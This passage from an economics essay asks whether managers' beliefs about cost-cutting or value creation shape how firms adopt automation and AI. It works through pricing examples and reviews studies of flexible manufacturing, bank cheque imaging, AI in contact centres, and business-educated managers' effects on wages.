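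The example makes the tool look better for jobs than most tools would be, because labour is the only cost. If labour is instead 30 per cent of the original unit cost and materials are the rest, the same tool lowers unit cost only from 50 to 47. With an elasticity of 2, the best price is 94, and even a manager who sets that price needs 9 per cent fewer people than before. The cost-cutter needs 20 per cent fewer and forgoes less than half a per cent of profit. So in a firm that spends mostly on materials, a manager's view affects fewer jobs, but a cost-cutting view also costs the owners almost nothing.

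Both managers here use the tool to make the same product. If they had used it to make a better one, as many Finnish manufacturers in a study of machine purchases did, demand would have changed.

### Savings are easier to document

The arithmetic shows that a manager could ignore new customers at little cost, but it does not explain why anyone would. One reason may be the way firms approve spending. *The AI Value Levers* (Schatsky, 2026) covers 22 uses of generative AI that executives thought had helped their companies. In 91 per cent of these, the AI automated tasks that workers had done before. Schatsky attributes this partly to an old habit of justifying information technology by its savings. Finance executives sit on the committees that approve it, so proposals tend to focus on costs even when their backers expect other benefits. He quotes James Kaplan, a McKinsey partner, as saying of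 cloud computing that growth is "organizationally a harder business case to make".

The managers of the call centre in the earlier example might have to convince such a committee. Dismissing 20 agents who cost $50,000 each would save $1 million a year, which anyone can check against the payroll. Opening on Sundays would add a forecast $1.5 million of profit from customers who would otherwise have left. If the committee counts unproven gains at half their forecast value, it will value the Sunday plan at $750,000 and choose the dismissals.

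The committee may be right to halve the forecasts, because people who want money for a project often exaggerate its benefits. Halving them is a bias only if the forecasts are more accurate than the committee thinks. Schatsky also cites a Deloitte survey in which 40 per cent of companies had reduced costs with AI and 20 per cent had increased revenue. This could mean that firms neglect growth, that AI is better at saving money, or that savings are easier to count. His interviews can't show which explanation is right, because he found the executives through his professional network and they chose uses they believed had worked.

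If the bias exists, it may come more from a firm's rules than from its manager's beliefs. A chief executive with the value-creation view might still lay off workers because her finance department accepts only job cuts as evidence of a project's return. But she could tell the committee to count forecast revenue in full, or take the decision away from it. Her view would then affect adoption through the rules she sets, so a researcher would need to know both how the firm approves projects and what its chief executive believes.

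### Managers disagree about demand

Two managers who both want profit can also make different choices because they expect customers to respond differently to a price cut. In the worked example, suppose a manager believes the elasticity is 1.67 when it is really 2. The formula then gives a best price of 100 at a unit cost of 40, so she leaves the price alone and dismisses a fifth of the staff. She expects that a price of 80 would bring sales of 1,450 units, when it would really bring 1,562.5. Without this forecasting error of about 7 per cent, she would have cut the price and expanded the workforce by a quarter.

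This manager has no preference for cutting costs, but an outsider could not tell her apart from one who does. The story fits a new chief executive better than a long-serving one, because someone who had always believed in an elasticity of 1.67 would have charged 125 before the tool arrived.

Managers who underestimate demand may also keep doing so, because they see little evidence that they are wrong. A firm that dismisses 20 people sees the saving in its next payroll, but if it never lowers its price, it doesn't find out how many customers it could have had.

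Forecasts do influence some decisions. In February 2026 Jack Dorsey, the chief executive of the payments company Block, announced 4,000 layoffs, nearly half of its workforce. Schatsky considers these clearly anticipatory because Dorsey attributed them to changes he expected AI to bring. Aprio, an American accounting firm, told Schatsky that AI was freeing about 20,000 hours of work every four months. It plans to use those hours to serve more clients without hiring. But Aprio had grown by 16 per cent the previous year, excluding acquisitions, so its managers may simply have had more customers to serve. To separate belief from demand, a researcher would need forecasts that managers of similar firms made before they bought the tool, and firms rarely publish those.

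### Practices that work in bundles

The Stanford economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed why the sceptic's assumption that a manager can judge a tool by itself can fail. *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* (1990) models the change from mass production to firms with flexible equipment, many products and a quick response to the market. The central idea, which they explain in a later essay on Japan, *Complementarities and Systems* (1994), is that practices are complements if doing more of one raises the return to doing more of another.

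Suppose a factory with dedicated machines and narrowly trained workers earns 100. With flexible machines but no extra training, it would earn 90, because the workers couldn't reprogram the machines. With extra training but the old machines, it would earn 95, because the workers couldn't use their new skills. With both, it would earn 120. Buying the flexible machines therefore lowers earnings by 10 if the firm doesn't train its workers, but raises them by 25 if it has already trained them.

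A manager who assesses each proposal separately will reject both, and will be right each time. Another manager may try the whole bundle because she believes in skilled, flexible production. Both want profit and can defend their decisions with figures, but they end up with different machines and workforces. Milgrom and Roberts used this reasoning to explain why foreign companies often failed when they copied single Japanese practices. They also pointed out that a firm's results may get worse until it makes the last change, which leads managers to abandon the reform. A strong belief could help a firm persist through that period, but it could equally keep a mistaken manager's firm at 90 for years.

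Some evidence suggests that firms do choose practices together. *Complementarity and Cost Reduction* (Helper, 1997) compared car-parts suppliers that had employee involvement programmes in 1988 with those that did not. The two groups cut costs by equal amounts but in very different ways, and those without the programmes did so largely by increasing volume. If both ways work equally well, profit alone can't predict which one a supplier will choose. *Three-Way Complementarities* (2012) examined 189 firms over 11 years and found that software for managing staff was most common in firms that also had performance pay and analysed data about their employees.

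Neither study measured what managers believed. A firm's current practices may explain its next purchase quite well on their own, since a factory that has already trained its workers gains from flexible machines whoever manages it. The manager's view would matter most when a firm is new or is changing several practices at once.

### Higher profit without higher productivity

Automation can also raise a firm's profit while making the economy less productive. Acemoglu and Restrepo show how this happens in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*. Some jobs pay more than the same worker could earn elsewhere, for example because of a union contract or because the employer wants to discourage people from leaving. Economists call the difference a rent. In the model, a firm automates a task if:

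w × μ / ψ ≥ 1 / (q × k)

Here w is what the worker could earn in a job without rents, and μ is the ratio of actual pay to that wage. The worker's productivity in the task is ψ, the machine's is k, and the machine's price is 1/q. A higher μ makes automation more attractive, although μ does not measure how well the machine does the task.

Suppose a welder earns $27 an hour at a car plant but could produce $20 an hour in her next-best job, and a robot can do the same welding for $25. The plant saves $2 an hour by replacing her, but she loses $7 an hour when she moves to the other job, so together they are $5 an hour worse off. That $5 is the difference between the $25 spent on the robot and the $20 of other work that would be given up by keeping her at the plant.

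The welder's rent of 35 per cent matches Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate for the average American worker whom automation displaced from a well-paid job between 1980 and 2016. They estimate that savings from automation raised American productivity by 3 per cent over those years, but that the loss of such jobs offset 60 to 90 per cent of this gain. They measured rents using pay differences between similar workers in different industries and occupations, the pay people lose after a layoff, and quit rates. The result depends on rents being rigid, because if the welders could agree to work for $24, the plant would have no reason to buy the robot.

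A manager's view may not matter here, because in the model every firm that maximises profit buys the robot, and a manager with the value-creation view wants profit too. *Study*, an MIT News article about the research (Dizikes, 2026), quotes Acemoglu as saying that many managers might accept lower productivity in return for higher profit, and that "It depends on their priorities and values." But to refuse the robot, a manager would have to give up $2 an hour for the sake of the welder or the economy. That would show her attitude to sharing profit with workers rather than her view of how a firm earns it.

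A manager's beliefs about profit matter if the high wage brings better work. Suppose a well-paid welder makes fewer mistakes, and so produces 10 per cent more good welds an hour than the robot. Her labour then costs about $24.50 for the amount of welding the robot does for $25, and the plant should keep her. A manager who regards the extra $7 as waste will overlook her higher output. One who believes good pay produces good work will look for such gains, but may also see them where they don't exist.

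Acemoglu and Restrepo studied 500 groups of workers and 49 industries but had no data on what managers intended, so their evidence can't show which kind of manager is more common. Dizikes writes that firms have used automation to control wages, but the same pattern would appear if firms had simply bought whatever machines saved them money.

### How elastic demand can make a cost-cutter look generous

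A firm that buys robots and then hires more people may still have a manager who thinks only about costs, because elastic demand can produce the same result as the value-creation view. Suppose two such managers, who both know how to set a price, run factories where labour is 30 per cent of unit cost, and both get the tool from the worked example. Employment falls by 9 per cent if the elasticity of demand is 2, but rises by 2 per cent if it is 4, because a small price cut then brings in far more customers. The difference comes from how customers respond to price, so a researcher could not infer the managers' views from these employment figures.

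Japan may be a real example. In *Robots and Employment*, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2022) studied Japanese industry from 1978 to 2017, using differences in how fast prices fell for different kinds of robot. Welding robots, which vehicle makers use heavily, became much cheaper, while the assembly robots that electronics makers use fell less in price. A 1 per cent fall in the price of an industry's robots raised its use of them by 1.54 per cent and its employment by 0.44 per cent. In local labour markets, one more robot per 1,000 workers raised employment by 2.2 per cent, whereas the corresponding American estimate was a fall of 1.6 per cent.

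Since Japanese manufacturers had a reputation for training and keeping their workers, it is tempting to attribute this contrast to management. Adachi and colleagues explain the Japanese result by scale: robots lowered costs and prices, and output grew. Leaving aside changes that affect all industries alike, their model gives:

Change in employment = task shift + (σ − ε) × change in unit cost

The changes are in percentages. The task shift is the work that passes from people to robots, σ measures how easily one task can replace another, and ε is the elasticity of demand. Suppose that robots lower unit cost by 10 per cent, the task shift is −8 per cent and σ is 0.5. Employment then rises by 7 per cent if ε is 2, but falls by 5 per cent if ε is 0.8. Japanese managers may also have been more willing to expand than American ones, but Adachi and colleagues did not measure the managers' beliefs.

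Elasticity also depends on whether one looks at a firm or a whole industry. *Competing with Robots* covers 55,390 French manufacturers, of which 598 adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. It reports that adopters increased their employment at the expense of competitors, and that total industry employment fell. Part of what looks like value creation in a single firm may therefore be customers taken from its competitors. *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?* (2020), which also uses French data, reports instead that industry employment rose with automation, but the increase was significant only in industries that faced international competition, where adopters presumably took some of their customers from foreign firms.

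To account for demand, a researcher should control for how customers responded to prices before the firm bought the tool. Sales growth after the tool arrives is as misleading a control as wages measured after a manager takes over. The two managers in the worked example employ different numbers of people only because one of them sells 56 per cent more than before, so controlling for that growth would hide the whole effect of their views.

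## Do firms use the same technology differently?

Once a firm has bought a technology, its managers' views can affect how the firm uses it only if it can be used in more than one way. To find out how much choice managers have, researchers have compared workplaces that installed much the same equipment. But these workplaces may also differ in their customers, products or staff, and any of these differences could explain why they use the equipment differently.

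### Flexible machines in two countries

A flexible manufacturing system is a group of computer-controlled machine tools that can switch from one part to another without a long stop. In *Postindustrial Manufacturing* (1986), Ramchandran Jaikumar of Harvard Business School compared 35 of these systems in the United States with 60 in Japan, together more than half of those installed in the two countries. The systems were about the same size, averaging seven machines in the United States and six in Japan, and they made metal parts of similar size and complexity.

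American users bought machines designed for variety but ran them much like dedicated mass-production equipment. The average American system made 10 kinds of part, against 93 for the average Japanese system, and produced about 1,700 of each part a year, against about 260 in Japan. American users added one new part a year, while Japanese users added 22. By these figures, an American system also produced fewer parts in total, roughly 17,000 a year compared with roughly 24,000 for a Japanese one.

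Jaikumar blamed American management. The contrast between the Japanese and American plants is too large to come from the machines alone, but managers' views are only one possible reason for it. Engineers made up over 40 per cent of the workforce at the Japanese companies and 8 per cent at the American ones, and a plant where few people can write a new program will not add many parts. Earlier managers may have caused this shortage by neglecting training, but anyone who took over such a plant in 1984 inherited it, regardless of their own views. Large Japanese companies also tended to keep their workers for decades, which made expensive training a safer investment.

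The firms' customers may also have differed. According to a National Academies Press volume on design and production, flexible systems are worth more to a manufacturer that works in batches and often changes what it machines. A company whose customers order the same crankcase every month doesn't need to make 93 kinds of part. But it also has little use for a flexible system, so under this explanation the American managers still made a mistake, which was to buy one.

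Eighteen of the Japanese companies' systems ran unattended for part of the time, while none of the American systems did. The firms that made the greater variety of products had also gone furthest in doing without workers.

### One bank, two floors

Comparing departments within one firm removes many of these differences. *Upstairs, Downstairs* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2002) studied two departments of one of the twenty largest American banks, which it called Cabot Bank. Both departments handled cheques, worked in the same building and reported to the same vice-president. In 1994 both got cheque imaging, in which a high-speed camera photographs each cheque so that several people can view it on screen at once. The bank also bought software to read the amounts. Over 15 months the researchers interviewed 25 managers, supervisors and clerks, watched the work for about ten hours in each department,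 and collected the bank's records of pay and productivity.

The downstairs department processed ordinary deposits, 2.8 million cheques a day. Before imaging, a "proof machine operator" took a bundle of cheques, removed the staples, keyed in the amounts, added them up and looked for the mistake if the total didn't match the deposit slip. The new software took over keying in the amounts on legible cheques, about 57 per cent of all cheques by 1999. The bank split the remaining work into three jobs, on the advice of the company that sold the equipment. One worker prepared the cheques, another deciphered the amounts that the software couldn't read, and a third tracked down discrepancies.

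The upstairs department dealt with exceptions, the roughly 3 per cent of cheques that needed individual attention. Each clerk handled one kind, such as overdrafts, requests to stop a payment, or signatures on large cheques. A customer who was short of money and stopped a large cheque could trigger all three. Three clerks would search for the same piece of paper in a box, and the customer might be wrongly charged two fees. The vice-president wanted "fewer people doing more work in more interesting jobs". His managers asked the clerks what irritated them. As a result, the bank gave each clerk 80 hours of training and then assigned them every kind of exception for a block of accounts.

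| | Downstairs: ordinary deposits | Upstairs: exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| **Jobs before** | One job with several steps | A separate job for each kind of exception |
| **Jobs after** | Three narrow jobs | One broad job |
| **Workers needed** | From 67 to 53 per million cheques (−21%) | From 650 to 470 per 65,000 exceptions (−28%) |
| **Average hourly pay, in 1998 dollars** | From $10.03 to about $10.27, before bonuses | From $10.64 to $13.50 |

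The $10.27 is an average over the three new downstairs jobs, weighted by the number of people in each. Workers who removed staples earned $9.51, while the fastest keyers made $13.50 with their bonuses. The figures somewhat overstate the rise upstairs, because the earlier one leaves out the fifth of the staff who were in higher grades. Even so, pay clearly rose more upstairs, where the bank had made the jobs broader.

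This contrast is hard to attribute to a view of management, because one vice-president was in charge of both floors. Each department had its own senior manager under him, and those two might have disagreed. But Murnane told The American Prospect (2003) that the two departments' managements were "equally humane" and that the downstairs work simply offered more opportunities to replace people with computers.

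Autor and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks on each floor. Downstairs, they suspect, the bank had kept all the steps in one job because passing paper cheques between workers was slow. Images of the cheques took almost no time to pass on, so the bank could now divide the work among specialists. Upstairs, the exceptions on an account were connected, and a clerk who saw a request to stop a payment could anticipate the mistaken overdraft that might follow. Combining the tasks prevented errors that specialists would have missed. Customer service also mattered more upstairs, where branches rang up with complaints.

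Managers did have a real choice upstairs. A Cabot manager told the researchers that some other banks had installed imaging and kept the clerks' narrow jobs. Cabot reorganised the department before imaging arrived, and the number of clerks needed for the same work fell from 650 to 530 while paper cheques were still kept in boxes. Imaging then reduced it to 470. So two-thirds of the reduction came from a change that the bank could apparently have made years earlier. When the researchers asked why it hadn't, the managers said they had been busy absorbing the banks Cabot had bought. This is a problem for the sceptic's view that all profit-seeking managers make the same calculations, because Cabot's managers had not looked for a profit that was available.

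The upstairs department had the better jobs but lost 180 positions, nearly all of them held by people who had not gone beyond high school, and its managers began to recruit college graduates. It avoided layoffs only because 30 per cent of the clerks left every year anyway. Downstairs, the staff grew from 67 to 148 between 1988 and 1998 because acquisitions nearly tripled the number of cheques. A researcher who looked only at headcounts would have wrongly concluded that the downstairs department, where the jobs were narrow, was the one run for the benefit of its workers.

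In the equation for a fair test, b is the effect of the manager's view. The evidence from Cabot suggests that b varies with the task. It may be close to zero where the work is mostly reading legible numbers, since hardly any manager would pay people to key in what software reads for less. It may be much larger where the work requires judgement and someone has to decide who does what. A single estimate of b for a whole bank would average the two effects and be inaccurate for both floors.

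Levy similarly told *The American Prospect* that the nature of the work usually determines which tasks go to computers, and that managers then decide how to combine the remaining tasks into jobs. This gives managers less discretion than the phrase "managers choose how to use technology" suggests, but at Cabot their decisions affected how much people earned and how interesting their work was.

### Tellers, clinics and car parts

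*It's Not Just the ATMs* (Hunter, Bernhardt and colleagues, 2001) compares two American banks where the researchers interviewed staff between 1997 and 1999. At both banks, restructuring and new technology raised the earnings of employees with college degrees. But the banks followed different strategies for less skilled jobs, so the effects on tellers differed. The researchers conclude that technology creates opportunities to reform work but does not determine what happens to jobs and pay, which are "contingent on managerial strategies".

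A bank's strategy may not reflect its managers' view of management, because its market may force the strategy on it. In a Wharton Magazine interview about call centres, which banks were then expanding, Larry Hunter said managers might well use technology to make the jobs narrow and boring. His reasons were that this lowers labour costs, customers won't pay for better service, and American banks have no unions to object. None of these reasons depends on what managers believe about how firms make money in general.

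Hunter also said that wages can determine how jobs are designed. An employer who has to pay $13 an hour will find a way to get $13 worth of work out of each person, he said, while one who pays $5.25 has less reason to try. In Tampa and San Antonio, so many companies had opened call centres that starting wages rose to $11 or $12. Firms that had planned for cheap labour then did not know how to make their centres efficient. A manager in that position might start to train people and broaden their jobs because wages had risen, even if her view of management had not changed.

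With his colleague Patrick Harker, Hunter also studied 200 branches of a single bank over two years. The bank wanted each branch to satisfy customers, increase sales, move routine business to cash machines and telephones, and keep costs low. About a tenth of the branches did well on all four goals, and most of the others did better on some at the expense of others. The local market didn't seem to explain the difference, since Hunter and Harker found good and bad branches in rich suburbs and distressed areas alike. This is evidence against the idea that customers decide everything. Hunter attributed the successful branches' results to consistent messages from management and to employees who understood how the goals fitted together. But managers with either a cost-cutting or a value-creating view could run a branch this way.

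In *Technological Change at Work*, Adam Seth Litwin (2011) kept the technology closer to constant by studying clinics of Kaiser Permanente, a large American health-care organisation, as it introduced one electronic health-record system across them. The system improved performance more in clinics where employees were more involved in decisions about their work. The clinics had the same owner and software, and Kaiser had an agreement with its unions that protected jobs, so neither the software nor labour institutions can easily explain the difference. But a capable manager would probably both involve employees more and introduce any new system more smoothly. Litwin's result also concerns how well the system worked, so a manager who cared only about costs could accept it and involve employees to make the system work better.

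*Who Profits from Industry 4.0?* (Helper, Martins and Seamans, 2019) describes two approaches to automation among car-parts suppliers. In one, engineers and outside specialists design the system and try to depend as little as possible on the people who run it. In the other, production workers help to interpret machine data and use it to improve the process. Much the same sensors can serve both approaches, as Zuboff's theory would predict. But suppliers do not choose freely between them, because carmakers press them for lower prices and can give the next contract to someone else. A supplier that may lose its main customer in two years has less reason to pay to teach operators to analyse data. The two approaches also raise the circularity problem, because a supplier's use of the technology determines which group it belongs to.

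### AI in contact centres

Contact centres are a good place to repeat these comparisons with AI because many of them buy similar tools for similar conversations, and they have long been among the first workplaces to use new technology to restructure jobs (Doellgast, O'Brady and colleagues, *AI in contact centers*, 2023). No study of AI has yet closely compared two centres with the same software and the same kind of caller. The most informative case is Deutsche Telekom, the German telephone company, which Virginia Doellgast and Nell Geiser describe in *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2025).

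Deutsche Telekom's call-centre agents have an AI assistant that looks up information during calls. They can decide whether and how to use it. Most use it and correct its mistakes, which improves the answers it gives to everyone. The company also analyses recorded calls with speech software, but supervisors have only restricted access to data about individuals and must use it to develop people, not to discipline them. Another tool, introduced under a 2024 agreement, builds rosters from the shifts workers ask for.

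Managers agreed to these rules with the works council, the body that German employees elect to represent them. In the mid-2010s the council spent eight months analysing how digital tools would affect the workforce. Since then management has had to consult the council before buying new technology, and they jointly decide whether to ban a tool or negotiate over its use. A joint committee reviews AI systems against ethical rules. An older agreement, from 2010, requires the company to use automation first to reduce subcontracting.

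Managers reported that service-quality scores rose and fewer customers had to call back about an unsolved problem. Doellgast and Geiser argue that job security and limits on monitoring encouraged the company to invest in tools that make agents more skilled. This is plausible because an agent who expects the assistant to replace her has little reason to correct its errors.

But the evidence is thin. The managers who reported the improvements had helped to design the policy. Doellgast and Geiser give no figures for the improvements and do not compare the company with one that bought similar tools without such agreements. Geiser is the research director of the Communications Workers of America, a union that wants American employers to follow the German example. The 2010 agreement may have protected Deutsche Telekom's own staff partly at the expense of its subcontractors' employees, who would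 lose work first and whose jobs would not appear in the company's headcount.

It is also unclear whether anyone at Deutsche Telekom held the value-creation view, because a manager who believed only in cutting costs would have had to sign much the same agreements. *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier comparative research that found employers invested in skills most consistently where laws and collective bargaining had ruled out cheaper strategies. If this is right, a manager's view would predict less about how a firm adopts technology in Germany than in the United States, because German managers have fewer options.

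Labour law can't be the whole explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied an American software company that also let its agents ignore its AI assistant's suggestions. The way a technology is used can also change without new software. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, hotel housekeepers in Las Vegas who had to use a room-cleaning app won back control over the order in which they cleaned rooms by analysing the app's data.

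The task probably matters in contact centres as it did at Cabot. An interviewee in the BBC's *Will AI mean the end of call centres?* recommended simple rules-based software for parcel companies, because people can ask only so many questions about a parcel. Those calls resemble the legible cheques processed downstairs at Cabot. A call disputing three connected charges on a phone bill is more like one of Cabot's exceptions, and a company that gets mostly such calls has more reason to keep skilled agents. A researcher should therefore check whether two contact centres receive similar kinds of calls before comparing their managers.

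### Why contrasting cases can't show how common discretion is

These studies show that technology alone doesn't determine how firms use it. Flexible machines made 10 kinds of part in one country and 93 in another, and among banks with the same imaging equipment, some gave their clerks narrow jobs and others gave them broad ones. The studies are much weaker evidence that managers' views explain the differences, because none of the researchers measured those views before the firms installed the technology.

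They also give little evidence of how often firms differ. Suppose that 100 contact centres buy the same AI assistant, and 95 use it to cut staff while five use it to improve the service. A researcher who wants an interesting comparison will visit one of each, and the resulting paper would look the same if the split had been 50 to 50. With the 95 to five split, an outsider who knew nothing about a centre's managers could guess that it would cut staff and be right 95 per cent of the time, whereas with an even split, knowing the managers' views might help a great deal.

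Researchers can study only the firms that let them in, and managers who are proud of a reorganisation are presumably more willing to do so, which adds a further bias. At Cabot, the managers also supplied the productivity figures, which Autor and colleagues could not check independently.

Jaikumar's study has less of this problem because he covered more than half of the existing systems, so the difference he found was typical of the two countries at the time. But American and Japanese companies differed in so many ways that his numbers can't isolate the effect of management. The departments at Cabot had far more in common, but there were only two of them to compare. A better estimate of how much discretion managers have would need a random sample of firms that bought a particular tool, with records of their customers, wages and tasks from before the purchase.

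## Do managers' training and beliefs change what their firms adopt?

Acemoglu and colleagues studied business degrees, which are one proxy for a manager's view of management. They followed thousands of American and Danish firms to see what happened after a manager with such a degree took over. They mainly studied pay, but also looked at jobs, investment and, in Denmark, robots.

### What changes when a business manager arrives

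The US data link the education of chief executives at about 9,900 listed companies to census records of payrolls and revenue, and to the earnings of individual workers in 22 states and the District of Columbia. The Danish data come from government registers that link private firms to their employees from 1995 to 2011. Danish managers count as business managers if they studied business at any level, from a short course to a doctorate.

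Their main method is an event study, which lines firms up by the year each appointed its first business manager. It compares 1,300 American and 2,366 Danish firms that made such an appointment with firms that never had a business manager, adjusting for differences in industry, region and size. If pay moved in parallel in the two groups before the appointment and diverged afterwards, the appointment may well have caused the divergence.

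Pay at the two groups of firms did move in parallel before the appointments. Five years after the appointment, they found that earnings had fallen by 3 per cent in Denmark relative to the comparison firms, compared with the 6 per cent fall in the United States mentioned earlier. The labour share fell by 5 percentage points in the United States and 3 in Denmark. Business managers mostly achieved this by giving smaller raises rather than by cutting pay in money terms.

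The American estimate for the labour share is the weakest of these. The census data do not include value added, so the researchers measured wages as a share of sales. That share fell by 1.7 percentage points from an average of 26 per cent, and they converted the proportional fall into percentage points of value added. The conversion assumes that suppliers' share of sales did not change. When the researchers also allowed for the possibility that an earlier downward trend had continued, they could no longer rule out a zero effect on the American labour share.

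They detected no gain in output, investment, employment or productivity, although profits rose by about 1.5 per cent of assets in both countries. Over the following five years, the share of the original staff who left was on average 4.4 percentage points higher under business managers in the United States and 5.1 points higher in Denmark, where the best-paid workers were the most likely to leave. The firms mostly replaced them with people of similar education and earnings, so headcount could hold steady even though more of the original staff had left.

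Pay did not fall when one manager without a business degree succeeded another, which suggests that a change of manager does not by itself lower pay. In Denmark, pay also did not fall when the new manager had an engineering degree, but Acemoglu and colleagues show in their appendix that employment fell by about 2 per cent. This estimate is only just statistically significant, and they did not check it against retirements as they did for business degrees. Still, it is a reason not to assume that managers with business degrees cut jobs and those with engineering degrees do not.

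They estimate that the spread of business managers explains about a fifth of the slowdown in American wage growth since 1980. Workers who stayed with their firm lost 8.4 per cent over five years, or about 1.7 per cent a year, and the estimate makes the strong assumption that this yearly loss continues indefinitely. If the loss stops after five years, moving an extra 20 per cent of workers under business managers would have lowered average wages by about 1.7 per cent in total, a small part of the slowdown.

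### Whether the degree is the cause

A firm that needs to save money may hire a business graduate to do it. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for cases where the previous manager had died or left at 62 or older. In Denmark, 14 deaths and 276 retirements of this kind preceded a switch to a business manager. Earnings then fell by 3 per cent within five years and the labour share by 3.8 percentage points, much as in the full sample. In the United States, earnings fell by 5.2 per cent after retirements, but the average over the five years is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

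A retirement explains why the job was vacant, but not why the board chose a business graduate to fill it. To deal with this, they used an instrument, meaning something that changes the chance of such an appointment and affects pay in no other way. Their instrument was the share of outside directors who had business degrees. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, the chance that the board chose a business manager was nearly 6 percentage points higher. The resulting estimate is that a business manager lowers earnings by 5 to 7 per cent. The estimate for jobs is much less precise and does not rule out a 10 per cent cut in employment.

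Directors with business degrees might want lower wages whoever runs the company. Acemoglu and colleagues answer that such boards had no visible effect on pay before the old chief executive retired. This answer is decent but incomplete, because a chief executive who had run the firm for decades may have resisted the board until he left. Acemoglu and colleagues add that if boards appoint business managers to hold down wages, the boards must think business managers are good at it, which would be enough for someone who only wants to forecast pay.

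It is also unclear whether business schools change how people think or attract those who already think this way. In a 2022 version of the paper, Acemoglu and colleagues used the influence of role models on Danes' choice of degree to separate the two, and concluded that the education itself was responsible. In the 2025 version, they leave the question to a companion paper, but report that pay fell by 3.6 per cent within five years under Danish managers who graduated after 1980, when business schools were teaching shareholder value more widely, and by 1.1 per cent under those who graduated earlier. However, the average falls over the five years were 2.5 and 1.9 per cent, and the margins of error are far too wide to tell them apart.

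### Who gets the money from a good year

Pay could fall behind because the firm has less to share or because the manager shares less of it. Acemoglu and colleagues separated these explanations by looking at export booms that the firm had done nothing to bring about. For each exporter they calculated:

Export demand = sum over products and countries of (firm's earlier export share × country's imports from elsewhere)

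Suppose pumps sold to Germany used to make up 60 per cent of a Danish company's exports, and valves sold to Sweden made up the other 40 per cent. If Germany's purchases of pumps from countries other than Denmark rise by 20 per cent and Sweden's purchases of valves don't change, the company's export demand rises by 12 per cent. Neither its managers nor new technology caused that rise.

After a boom in export demand, Danish firms exported more, earned more and hired more people, whether or not their managers had business degrees. A 10 per cent rise in value added per worker came with a 1.7 per cent rise in hourly wages under managers without business degrees, but wages hardly changed under those with them. Neither group cut wages when export demand fell. The American results show the same pattern but are less precise.

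Acemoglu and colleagues also compared the same Danish firms before and after a business manager took over. The response of hourly wages to an export boom fell by about half and that of annual earnings by 60 per cent, but both remained statistically different from zero. Their statement that the sharing "ceases" afterwards therefore seems too strong.

The gap in pay reflects a decision about who should get the proceeds of these booms, which is the fourth outcome that a manager's view might predict. The gap can't be a side effect of automation, because demand from foreign customers caused the booms.

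### Whether these managers hold the cost-cutting view

The evidence that business managers lean towards the cost-cutting view comes from the section of American annual reports where management discusses the results. The researchers started with phrases such as "cost reduction", "labor costs" and "reengineering", and used software to find other words that appear in similar contexts. They then counted how often the words on the resulting list appeared in each report, and did the same for shareholder value and for employees.

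After a business manager arrived, the score for lean thinking rose by 0.06 standard deviations and the score for shareholder value by 0.08. These changes are small, enough to move a typical company from the middle of the ranking to about the 52nd or 53rd percentile. The score for employees did not change measurably.

The direction of the result fits the cost-cutting view, but the researchers did not score language about new products or better quality, so business managers who wrote more about costs might have written more about products too. The emphasis on costs persisted when a manager without a business degree later took over, which Acemoglu and colleagues interpret as a lasting effect of the business manager. It could equally mean that the language of an annual report depends more on the company than on the person in charge.

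### Robots, outsourcing and occupations

Acemoglu and colleagues found that robot purchases, outsourcing and the mix of occupations all stayed about the same after a manager with a business degree arrived. If such managers lean towards cutting labour costs, one might have expected them to buy more labour-saving machines. The evidence comes only from Denmark, and the data from firm registers end in 2011.

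How much we can conclude from this depends on how large an effect the study could have missed. The table shows average changes over the five years after the appointment, so the fall in earnings it shows is smaller than the fall at the end of that period. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals, calculated from the standard errors.

| Outcome | United States | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
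| **Earnings per worker** | −3.7% (−6.4 to −0.9) | −2.3% (−3.5 to −1.0) |
| **Employment** | −2.3% (−8.3 to +3.7) | +0.5% (−2.0 to +3.1) |
| **Investment, in points of sales** | −0.2 (−0.9 to +0.6) | −0.6 (−1.3 to +0.04) |
| **Robots per 1,000 workers** | no data | +0.22 (−0.34 to +0.78) |
| **Outsourcing costs, in points of sales** | no data | −0.01 (−0.3 to +0.3) |
| **Staff in low-wage occupations, in points** | no data | −0.9 (−2.1 to +0.3) |

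The range for robots is wide. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) puts the increase in American robots between 1993 and 2007 at about one per 1,000 workers. The study of Danish business managers would have reported no effect even if those managers had added robots equal to three-quarters of that increase, or removed robots equal to a third of it.

The average also includes shops, accountants and cleaning firms that had no use for robots. If one in ten Danish employees worked in a factory that might buy robots, an average effect of 0.78 robots per 1,000 workers would be 7.8 per 1,000 in those factories, or nearly four extra robots in a plant with 500 workers.

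The result for outsourcing is more informative because it rules out a change of more than about 0.3 per cent of sales. The result for occupations is less informative because the share of staff in low-wage occupations could have fallen by two percentage points, the kind of change one would expect if a firm automated routine jobs. The American estimate for employment is consistent with a cut of 8 per cent, so "no effect on jobs" is a much safer conclusion for Denmark than for the United States.

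Danish investment is the only measure that may have changed. It fell by 0.6 percentage points as a share of sales, compared with an average of 4.9 per cent, but the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It was significant in two of the appendix checks by Acemoglu and colleagues, one comparing firms of the same age and the other using only firms that they could observe every year. When export demand rose by 10 per cent, business managers raised investment by 2.7 per cent, less than the 3.6 per cent increase under other managers. With so many outcomes tested, a few such results could be due to chance. But they all suggest that business managers bought less equipment, if their purchases changed at all, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they were replacing people with machines.

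### Wages instead of machines, or machines that came too late?

One reading of these results is that the cost-cutting view affects wages but not the adoption of machines. A manager can reduce labour costs by paying people less for the same work, which requires no engineers or capital. The details fit this reading quite well. Business managers did not cut spending on materials or rent, so they were not simply thriftier. In Denmark, union members' pay fell behind but other workers' pay did not. In both countries, the labour share fell more in concentrated industries, where firms presumably had more profit to share.

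Lower wages also reduce the savings from buying a machine, as in the example of the welder and the robot. Firms can remove a wage premium by cutting pay or by automating the job. According to the study of rent dissipation that Dizikes describes, firms that automated the jobs of workers who earned such premiums account for about 10 percentage points of the growth in American income inequality. A business manager may therefore be keener on robots than other managers but have less need for them. These two effects could cancel out, so even a precise estimate of zero effect wouldn't show that managers' views don't influence what firms buy.

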